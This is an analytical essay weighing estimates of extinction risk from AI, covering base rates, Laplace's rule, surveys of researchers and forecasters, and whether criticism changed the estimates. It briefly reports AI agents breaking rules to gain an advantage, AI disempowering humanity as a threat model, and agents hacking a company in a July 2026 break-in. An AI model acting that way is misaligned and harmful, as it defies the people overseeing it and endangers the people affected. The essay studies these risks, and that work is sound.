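The probability that the AI breaks rules to gain an advantage rises from 20% to about 93%. The probability that it would go as far as disempowering humanity rises only from 2% to 9.3%, and an AI that breaks rules but would stop short of that remains nine times as likely. Someone who already expected AI to break rules would learn even less. If they had started with a 2% chance that the AI doesn't break rules, an 88% chance that it does but would stop short of disempowering humanity, and a 10% chance that it would disempower humanity, the last figure would rise only to 10.2%.

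To tell the two kinds of rule-breaker apart, researchers would need to see what an AI does when it could gain much more by causing much greater harm. The agents at OpenAI had no opportunity to take over the world, so it is hardly reassuring that they didn't try. In a better test, researchers would give agents increasingly harmful ways to reach a goal, in a simulation the agents believed was real, and record where they stopped.

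## Does history supply a much lower starting probability?

If refuting an argument only returns people to the estimate they held before hearing it, that earlier estimate matters a great deal. Many critics would base it on history. No technology has ended humanity, and every past prediction of the end of the world has failed. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. The critics say a forecaster who does this should start far below 1% and move up only for strong evidence.

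Sceptics in the XPT argued this way in their teams' written summaries, which Hadshar quotes. Some members of one team thought that killing nearly everyone would be so hard that extinction was very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Others pointed to dates by which enthusiasts had wrongly predicted AGI would arrive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 collaboration listed more precedents: no technology that killed over a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has run entirely without people. The reader concluded that anyone who expects this to change has to explain why, whereas a sceptic need only cite the past.

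The superforecasters considered more than the historical record, though. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.0043% from natural causes, 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.38% from AI. The estimate for AI is about 90 times the estimate for natural causes.

### What counts as a trial

A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a clean record into a probability. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

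1 / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every frequency of the event from 0 to 100% was equally likely. With no trials, it gives a probability of 50%, and each trial without the event lowers that probability.

Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 4,000 periods of 75 years, so the rule gives a 0.025% chance of extinction in the next 75. But someone could count dangerous technologies instead. If humanity has survived 20 of them, the rule gives a 1/22, or 4.5%, chance that the next one kills everyone. Only the first count in the table comes from evidence, and the others are illustrative.

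| What counts as a trial | Trials survived | Chance of extinction in the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 75 years of human existence | 4,000 | 0.025% |
| A notable invention | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A dangerous technology | 20 | 4.5% |
| A technology that could kill most people | 2 | 25% |
| A machine more capable than people | 0 | 50% |

The last figure in the table is 2,000 times the first, even though no row includes an extinction. The rule gives the superforecasters' 0.38% after about 261 trials without an extinction, and 10% after eight.

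The starting figure also determines how much evidence a forecaster needs. To reach 10%, the arguments about AI have to multiply the odds by about 440 if the forecaster starts from 0.025%, but only by 2.3 if the forecaster starts from 4.5%.

Humanity's long survival is a poor guide to the risk from AI because almost nothing like AI existed during that time. A woman of 41 has lived through about 15,000 days, so Laplace's rule gives her about a 1 in 15,000 chance of dying tomorrow. If she is having heart surgery tomorrow, the death rate for that operation is a better guide to her risk.

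Counting technologies is closer to the question, but it requires judging which ones were dangerous. In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that people might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. He used a variant of Laplace's rule, 1/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of such inventions. For large *n*, it gives about half the probability that Laplace's rule does. His estimates of the chance of extinction within 50 years of a threatening invention ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%, depending on how he counted. By this formula, those figures correspond to about 81 and seven inventions respectively. He suggests treating such estimates as an upper bound, because the calculation ignores everything else people know, including how long humanity has survived.

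### How often nature kills a species

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of human history more carefully. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). They cautiously put the age of our species at 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so they consider a higher natural risk almost impossible. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the true natural risk is probably lower than that. Counting from the appearance of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

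Over 75 years, these three limits come to about 0.5%, 0.09% and 0.009%. Fossils of other animals support them. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which means each species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of going extinct in a given year.

The calculation only works for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk throughout the period, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude man-made ones. Nobody faced a nuclear weapon before 1945, so humanity's survival until then is no evidence that it can survive nuclear war. They note that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. They also caution against dismissing the risks of future technologies,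 including artificial general intelligence. A critic who applies the natural rate to AI is therefore applying it to a kind of risk they excluded.

The natural record shows that people are hard to wipe out by accident. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and defeat their efforts to learn and respond. People survived an enormous volcanic eruption 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

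Disasters that kill many people are much more common. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay by an AI researcher, counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about two a century. Events that killed 10% were about a tenth as frequent. At that rate, the chance of at least one event of that size in the next 75 years is 14%, which is too high to justify complacency about catastrophes in general. But all 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. The essay concludes that the existence of a new technology alone can't raise the risk far above the base rate, since people have developed many technologies and none has caused such a catastrophe.

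If the pattern held at every scale, so that events killing ten times the share of people were a tenth as frequent, something would kill everyone about once in 5,000 years, and humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago. The pattern must therefore stop holding somewhere between 10% and 100% of people killed. This supports the critics who say that a case for catastrophe needs a separate argument to become a case for extinction.

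### Animals that met a more capable species

People who worry about AI often start instead from the extinctions of very large animals that followed the arrival of humans. In the figures Freitas-Groff uses, half of all species of these animals died out between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. If AI is to humans what humans were to those animals, the starting probability of human extinction might be 50%.

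Freitas-Groff also tried dividing that figure by the eight living species of great ape, since as far as he knew only humans had caused widespread extinctions. This gives 6.25%, and dividing by the 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. The second division is hard to defend because the AI in question would be far more capable than people, while lemurs, for example, were never far more capable than every other animal around them.

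But the 50% figure comes from one newcomer with many victims, so it is closer to a single trial than to hundreds. The victims were also mostly large animals, and many smaller ones survived.

The causes of those extinctions test the comparison better than the percentage does. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, predators seldom wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey becomes scarce. Humans escaped the second limit by eating many kinds of food. They also spread almost everywhere, hunted in coordinated groups and used tools. Extinctions were least severe in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. The essay argues that AI shares some of these dangerous properties because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate, and it may seek power.

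People have more control over AI than mammoths had over humans, because people design and train AI and can switch it off. According to the essay, a newcomer that drives another species extinct must also be able to reproduce without that species. Today's AI can't yet do so, because it relies on people for chips, electricity and repairs. That could change if machines came to run the whole supply chain, and the risk from AI would then depend much more on the machines' goals.

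Other human species are a closer comparison in one respect, because they were intelligent and made tools. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say our lineage probably drove some of them extinct, and call this perhaps an early form of man-made extinction risk. This counts against the idea that intelligence and adaptability guarantee survival. But those species competed with another animal that needed much the same food and land. An AI's needs could overlap with ours much less, or much more if its goals led it to cover the land with power stations.

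Many animals, such as gorillas, have survived humans, but their future now depends largely on people. Freitas-Groff therefore also estimated how much of humanity's resources AI would control. His averages ranged from 16% to 26%, while his averages for the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from 0.03% to 4%. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the first is mostly a share of resources. In the forum post introducing the work, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he says the exercise lowered his estimate of the probability of extinction but made him think AI more important. His final estimates of both quantities were still higher than the starting figures he had calculated.

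The wide range for extinction comes largely from the method of averaging. The ordinary mean is about 4% and the geometric mean about 0.03%. The full range was from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff discusses the objection that this is just "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. He replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to get a high or low number. That is a fair defence of making the comparisons, but a range this wide cannot show that 5% is exaggerated.

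### The failed prophecies

Predictions of doom have a poor record. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return and the world to end on 22 October 1844. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Critics see warnings about AI as the latest in a long series.

Miller's prediction is much less useful as evidence than Ehrlich's. People can check a prediction of human extinction only if they are alive, so every such prediction they have checked was wrong, and this would be true even if some of the dangers had been real. Ehrlich predicted something that most people would survive, so people could have seen it come true. Its failure shows that an alarmed scientist can be badly mistaken.

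To turn such failures into a base rate, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as a serious warning of disaster, then list all such warnings, including the ones that proved right, which a list of famous failures leaves out. They would also need to separate the warnings by the kind of reasoning behind them, since the failure of Miller's prediction from the Bible is little evidence against a computer scientist's argument.

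Some XPT teams also cited failed predictions about AI itself. One team's summary said that AI experts and enthusiasts had erred towards "extreme optimism" about how soon advanced AI would come. That is a reason to expect advanced AI later, and so to lower an estimate of extinction by a near date, but not to think AI would be harmless when it came. The XPT's own forecasters, however, went on to underestimate AI progress.

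### What survivors can learn from surviving

The same problem affects the whole record of human survival. If 1,000 planets each developed 20 dangerous technologies, and each technology had a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 818 planets would still have people afterward. If the chance were 20%, about 12 would. Survivors in both cases would have the same historical record, in which no technology had ever killed everyone.

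Survivors therefore see a clean record whatever the risk was, but they can still learn from it. Someone who knows only that they live on one of the 830 planets should think it about 70 times as likely to be one of the safer ones as one of the more dangerous ones. Similarly, a man who has survived 20 rounds of Russian roulette has reason to suspect that the gun was empty.

If a species needs a very long time to produce scientists, any scientists will look back on a long history, even if most species like theirs went extinct early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this harder version of the problem in four ways. In the simplest, the ability to do science appears by chance, in one step that is equally likely at any time. However rare that step is, their most cautious upper limit on the extinction rate rises only from roughly 1 in 14,000 a year to 1 in 12,000. The rise is small because,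 if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that produced scientists would have done so quickly too, and would look back on a short history.

The long record is worthless as evidence only if scientists can't appear, or almost never appear, until a species is very old. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of such behaviour was evidently not fixed.

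Even their most extreme model excludes only the years before scientists appeared from the evidence. The years since count in full, and they include every modern technology that people have feared. The larger weakness of that record is that it is short. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving to today, so 81 years of survival are only weak evidence against even a risk that high.

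Nuño Sempere makes the related point that forecasters who underestimate a rare risk have a better record until it happens. Suppose a worldwide pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. There is an even chance that none will start for 34 years, which is most of a career, and throughout that time people who say the chance is almost zero will look better than people who correctly say 2%. Forecasting that nothing would change did well in the XPT partly for this reason.

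Testing forecasters on many different rare events would reveal the habit much sooner. But a forecaster who gives extinction zero probability will have a perfect record on that question as long as people exist, because no one would survive to record the error.

### If no comparison fits

Narayanan and Kapoor see the trouble with all these comparisons as a reason to give no number at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that how well a reference class fits is a "matter of degree". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on the past data used, which is good enough for an insurer. The chance of Greece leaving the euro was harder to estimate. Philip Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes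 of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction far harder still. They reject comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, because we can't learn from any of these whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

History gives a usable starting probability for some other dangers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* takes a base rate of about 25% a century from centuries of data on natural plagues, then notes that medicine is better now than for most of that time. No similar data exist for AI, and the range from 0.025% to 50% in the table of trials supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

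But this objection also counts against low estimates, so someone who accepts it can't cite the harmlessness of past technologies as a reason for 0.01%. A low estimate might still be right for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that nobody would accept an unexplained 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, although there is no record of alien landings to calculate from. People reject that number because of their general knowledge of the world. A critic could try to reject high estimates of AI extinction in the same way, but would have to argue about how AI works and how people would respond to it, so the dispute would again be about the premises.

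Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies on those who want to restrict freedom. They say they would examine underestimates just as closely if anyone used a low estimate to call for restrictions.

People can reasonably prefer a different rule. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. If AI might endanger people who never agreed to the risk, the same principle would require the company that wants to build it to show first that it is safe.

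The forum reader placed a different burden of proof, unrelated to freedom, on anyone who predicts a break with the past. Starting from a low base rate already imposes that burden. A forecaster who starts at 0.025% needs arguments strong enough to multiply the odds by hundreds to reach 10%. If the forecaster also discounts each argument because it predicts something unprecedented, they count the same fact twice.

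Even a well-chosen record of past technologies would not show governments what happens if they do nothing. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product. The history of dangerous technologies lacks one too. People survived nuclear weapons while negotiating treaties and installing safeguards, so their survival can't show that they would have been as safe without those precautions.

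## Have the estimates moved, and did the criticism move them?

Critics of high estimates have been publishing for several years, so their arguments have had time to persuade people. But published estimates can also change because AI has improved, an accident has frightened people, or researchers have surveyed different people or changed the question. The best evidence of persuasion would come from people who answered the same question twice and explained why their answer changed, but very little such evidence exists.

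### Carlsmith and his reviewers

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The person, the event and the deadline are the same, so the two figures are directly comparable. He announced the new figure in a note in his report's abstract but gave no reason for it there.

He changed his estimate before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and before the superforecasters reviewed his premises in May 2023, so neither prompted the change. The people he had invited to review the report may have influenced him, but they disagreed with each other. Soares and Kokotajlo gave far higher figures than his, while the median of the nine reviewers who answered every question was 3.5%. Moving towards that median would have lowered his estimate.

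The superforecasters put the whole chain of premises at 1%. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat in their direction, though not heavily, and gave three reasons:

- Their written arguments had not changed his mind much.
- He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.
- He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people think the risk is smaller than he does.

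His doubt about their record has held up well, since the first resolved XPT questions showed no clear link between short-run accuracy and views about long-run risk. If he really did allow for disagreement, that was reasonable, because someone who already knows that most careful outsiders disagree learns little from meeting a few more. But nobody else can check how large the allowance was, and anyone could use the same reply to dismiss any number of sceptics.

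"Somewhat" could still mean several percentage points. Suppose he started at 10% and averaged his log odds with the superforecasters'. Giving their estimate a fifth of the weight would lower his to 6.4%, and giving it half would lower his to 3.2%.

Few people have lowered an estimate and credited a critic. Robins did in 2025, citing the superforecasters among other things, but he reversed most of the reduction a year later. Freitas-Groff lowered his estimate of extinction after working through historical comparisons, a method the critics recommend. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because of growing public and political attention. They had become more hopeful about how people would respond to the danger, which is different from accepting that they had exaggerated it.

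### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered to pay for arguments that would change its estimates. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. The fund would pay $500,000 for an argument that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

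These terms favoured sceptics. To win the larger prize, a sceptic had to persuade the fund to divide its odds by about 6, while a pessimist had to persuade it to multiply them by 17. This partly answers Sempere's complaint that too few people search for arguments against doom, because for a few weeks a sceptic could have earned more from one good argument than most academics earn in a decade. But the fund collapsed in November, before the deadline for entries, so it never judged them.

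Open Philanthropy, which also funded work on AI safety, ran a smaller contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. Essays won for informing Open Philanthropy's thinking and did not have to change its estimates by a set amount. Most of the winning essays gave reasons to worry less. Freitas-Groff won a second prize for his historical comparisons, and Bates won a third prize for his essay on uncertainty.

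The judges said that they did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries, so a prize does not show that they accepted an essay's conclusion. The contest does show that a funder heavily invested in AI safety would pay for criticism and take it seriously. Without estimates from each judge before and after reading, outsiders can't tell how much the essays changed the judges' views.

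### Among researchers, the median doubled but the mean hardly rose

ESPAI is the longest series of estimates from machine-learning researchers. The table shows the median probability respondents gave that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that machines could outdo people at every task.

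| Round | Respondents | Venues sampled | Median risk | Even chance of such machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 700 | 2 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022 and 2016. But AI Impacts expanded its sample from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, so the two years' medians, both 5%, come from rather different groups.

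Those two medians are still informative, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds. Respondents brought forward their date for machines that can do everything by 12 years. That date had moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, according to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). The median risk stayed the same. These results are compatible because the question about extinction has no deadline, so a researcher can expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it any more likely to end badly.

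AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 people replied. It kept 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump. If 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% and 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if two of the 51 switch to 10%. The real split was similarly close in 2024, when 51% of respondents across the three versions of the question answered at least 10%.

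The mean rose much less. On the general version of the question it went from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. With all three versions combined, the mean in 2024 was 18.2%. Weighting the three 2023 means by the number of people who answered each version gives 16.6%. The increase is therefore about a tenth. (The combined comparison assumes that AI Impacts divided respondents among the versions in similar proportions both times.)

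Even a rise of that size could come from a change in who replied. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%. If a fifth of respondents in one round were worried researchers whose estimates averaged 40%, and everyone else's averaged 10%, the mean would be 16%. If the worried group grew to a quarter of respondents in the next round, the mean would rise to 17.5% without anyone changing their mind.

Answers to another question in the same survey make a real change somewhat more likely. The share of respondents who would be most optimistic if AI developed "much slower" over the next five years rose from 5% to 9%. But as many people wanted faster development as wanted slower development of any degree (34% each). I read the two results together as a small shift towards concern between 2023 and 2024, much smaller than a doubling.

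The answers behind the new median vary widely. Hanania, a political commentator, gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, so many people in the field hold something close to the critics' view.

Portfolio mentions a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Critics could also cite this result, but comparing it with the 10% wouldn't show that opinions had changed, because somebody who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here.

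The rise in the median is weak evidence that the critics didn't lower the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay earlier in 2024, so respondents could have read it, but most had probably never heard of it. AI Impacts did respond to criticism of the survey itself. In October 2025, Grace wrote the AI Impacts FAQ to correct what she saw as misunderstandings of the survey's methods, but this was ten months after respondents had answered.

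### Forecasters in 2022 and 2026

The XPT and LEAP asked almost the same question about a global catastrophe caused by AI. LEAP's forecasts were made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians that are not conditional on a particular speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) confirms the experts' figures for 2030 and 2050.

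| Group and year of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, XPT, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, XPT, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, LEAP, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 hardly changed between 2022 and 2026. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though little more than half of the original period was left. The share of the century's risk that they placed before 2030 rose from about 0.5% to about 4%. They seem to have decided that the danger could come sooner, but not that it was much larger overall. AI progress is the obvious explanation, since the superforecasters in the XPT had badly underestimated it. However, the 2026 group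 may not contain the same people, which could explain part of the change.

The experts' estimate for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, the biggest drop in any of these series. This is more likely to reflect a different set of experts than a change of mind. The XPT's AI experts were a small group, and many of its experts had ties to effective altruism, whereas LEAP draws on AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. If a broader panel gives a much lower answer to nearly the same question, that supports the critics' argument about selection effects, but it does not show that the critics persuaded anyone.

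The experts' median for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice the superforecasters' in 2026. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from a lower expert figure, probably because the panel changed. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the two groups reached the agreement that months of debate in the XPT failed to produce.

Much of a forecaster's estimate also depends on how fast they expect AI to improve. Someone who accepts the experts' medians for 2100 in both scenarios, and thinks the rapid one has a 20% chance and the slow one an 80% chance, should say 3.6%. If a year of impressive AI systems persuades them that the two are equally likely, they should say 6%. Their estimate has risen by two thirds although they think each kind of AI exactly as dangerous as before. (LEAP's real forecasts are medians over many people, so they don't combine this neatly.)

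The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

In the same survey, superforecasters were less worried than experts about an AI-driven event that kills hundreds of millions of people, but more worried about a smaller disaster. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

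LEAP has one comparison in which the same people answered the same question twice, but it concerns AI's importance, not its danger. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated AI on Nate Silver's scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups by about half.

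These people did revise their views, mostly upwards, and the superforecasters revised theirs by more. But they could expect AI to be more important without thinking it more dangerous. In the 2026 round, 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The institute would need to ask the same panel its questions about catastrophe again to find out whether their estimates of risk have risen too.

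### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured opinions before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public lecture of about 13 minutes based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

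Kestin, the moderator, raised counterarguments that he had collected beforehand from colleagues and from people working on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience therefore heard some criticism, but the alarming book's author was the only lecturer.

About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The question resembled ESPAI's, except that people were told to assume AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number.

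| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Range containing the median | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share giving 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Share agreeing that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about six percentage points. The ranges are 20 points wide in the middle of the scale, so a few people moving up by one range can move the median by 20 points. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

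Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard or read only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but they rightly call the evidence tentative, since a change in two people out of ten could easily be chance.

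Another result bears on the theory that people dismiss AI risk because they don't know the arguments. Before the lecture, people who knew the subject well gave no higher estimates than people who knew little. Field had found a weak link between knowledge and concern. But nearly everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everybody, so even those who knew little were unusually receptive.

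The study has no control group, and people answered the second survey right after hearing Soares speak, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. This ratio measures how much better the answers fit a tendency to move up than equal chances of moving up and down, not whether the audience was right to move.

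The high starting figures aren't evidence of a trend since ESPAI's 5% in 2023 either. The audience members had chosen to attend, and the assumption that nobody would restrain the companies could have raised their answers by itself. The evening does show that an hour of argument can move some newcomers in the direction the main speaker wants. It would be interesting to know how far Thorstad could move a similar audience the other way.

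### The statements of September 2026

Several prominent researchers publicly described the risk in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Most of their statements are hard to compare with anything they had said before, although journalists treated the statements as a sudden escalation.

The Los Angeles Times article leaves out a qualification to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low". His figure therefore depends on what companies build next, and pointing out that current chatbots can't kill everyone doesn't contradict it.

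Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but he gave no percentage in the remarks quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives two of his earlier guesses, a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI able to make human labour obsolete. The ten years in the second guess start whenever such AI arrives, while the September warning is about the years just ahead, so he could have kept both estimates and simply come to expect powerful AI sooner.

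Conflicting reports of Geoffrey Hinton's estimate can suggest a trend where there may be none. Axios gives it as 10 to 20%, and Growiec and Prettner give it as 50%. A reader might conclude that he had become much more worried or that the critics had persuaded him, depending on which figure they read first. To show that his estimate had changed, a researcher would need dated statements in Hinton's own words about the same outcome.

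Other figures came from a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving compared the chance to a coin toss. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, lists limitations that Palisade itself admits. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews when the report appeared.

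Alex Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking Thorstad had criticised at length, left Google DeepMind in June 2026. Common Dreams reports that in September he agreed with Coxon and said that plenty of researchers think their work could kill everyone. Turner gave no estimate of his own, but his statement at least shows that one prominent target of the criticism still took the danger seriously.

A burst of statements like this may reveal beliefs people had held for years. Coxon claimed that insiders were already expressing these fears in private. If so, researchers admitted to a higher risk in public in September 2026 without changing their private estimates.

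### Progress, incidents or persuasion?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the incident most likely to have changed people's estimates, but almost none of the group surveys could have measured its effect. The LEAP survey closed a month before it happened, and the latest ESPAI answers are from 2024. News reports that cited ESPAI's 10% alongside the events of that summer were using a figure that predated them.

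One survey of researchers came afterwards. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 people online, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century (Alliancy, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*). In ESPAI's December 2024 round, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

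The Cybernews survey can't show whether researchers' concern rose or fell after the break-in, because there is no earlier Cybernews round to compare it with. It is also hard to compare with ESPAI, because Cybernews asked about a "catastrophe" instead of extinction or disempowerment and set a deadline that ESPAI's general question lacks. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could shift such a share by about ten percentage points either way.

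The answers about the speed of development don't establish that support for slowing down has grown. Nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow down work on the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping, which is very probably the same result. In ESPAI, 34% chose slower development, but AI Impacts had asked them which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A person can answer that question differently from one about the most powerful models.

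An incident also moves an estimate only if it surprises the forecaster. The superforecasters in LEAP already thought a much deadlier or costlier event was more likely than not by 2050. Hubinger considered present models low-risk even after the break-in. Hundreds of agents hacking a company might confirm what people like these expected and leave their estimates unchanged.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a project that could measure such reactions. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched on 11 September 2026, combines forecasts of catastrophic events from several leading AI models and tracks them in close to real time. The institute says the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy, but nobody has tested either group on catastrophes of this size. The sample will also change whenever the institute replaces an old model with a new one.

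Where estimates changed, AI progress is the most likely cause. It fits the tenfold rise in the superforecasters' figure for 2030, the higher expectations of the 264 repeat panelists, and the reasons forecasters gave for thinking rapid progress would be more dangerous. It explains Carlsmith's change less well, since he made it before the releases that surprised most people, and it can't explain the fall in the experts' figure between the XPT and LEAP.

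Criticism has had little visible effect on the estimates, but its actual influence may have been larger. If impressive new systems raised the superforecasters' estimates while sceptical arguments lowered them, the two effects could have cancelled out and left the figure for 2100 near 2%. An experiment could separate them by giving a randomly chosen group the best case against high estimates, to see whether it persuades anybody. Neither Field's experiment nor the Harvard lecture did this, because both tested warnings.

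A fall in the estimates wouldn't necessarily show that the critics were right, because new restrictions on AI could also lower them. A reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that optimistic forecasts probably already include the chance that governments will ban or restrict the technology. The median expert and superforecaster in LEAP gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If that happened and estimates then fell, those who gave the warnings could claim as much credit as those who thought them exaggerated. Forecasters could make the cause clearer by giving a second estimate that assumes no new restrictions, as the audience at Harvard did.
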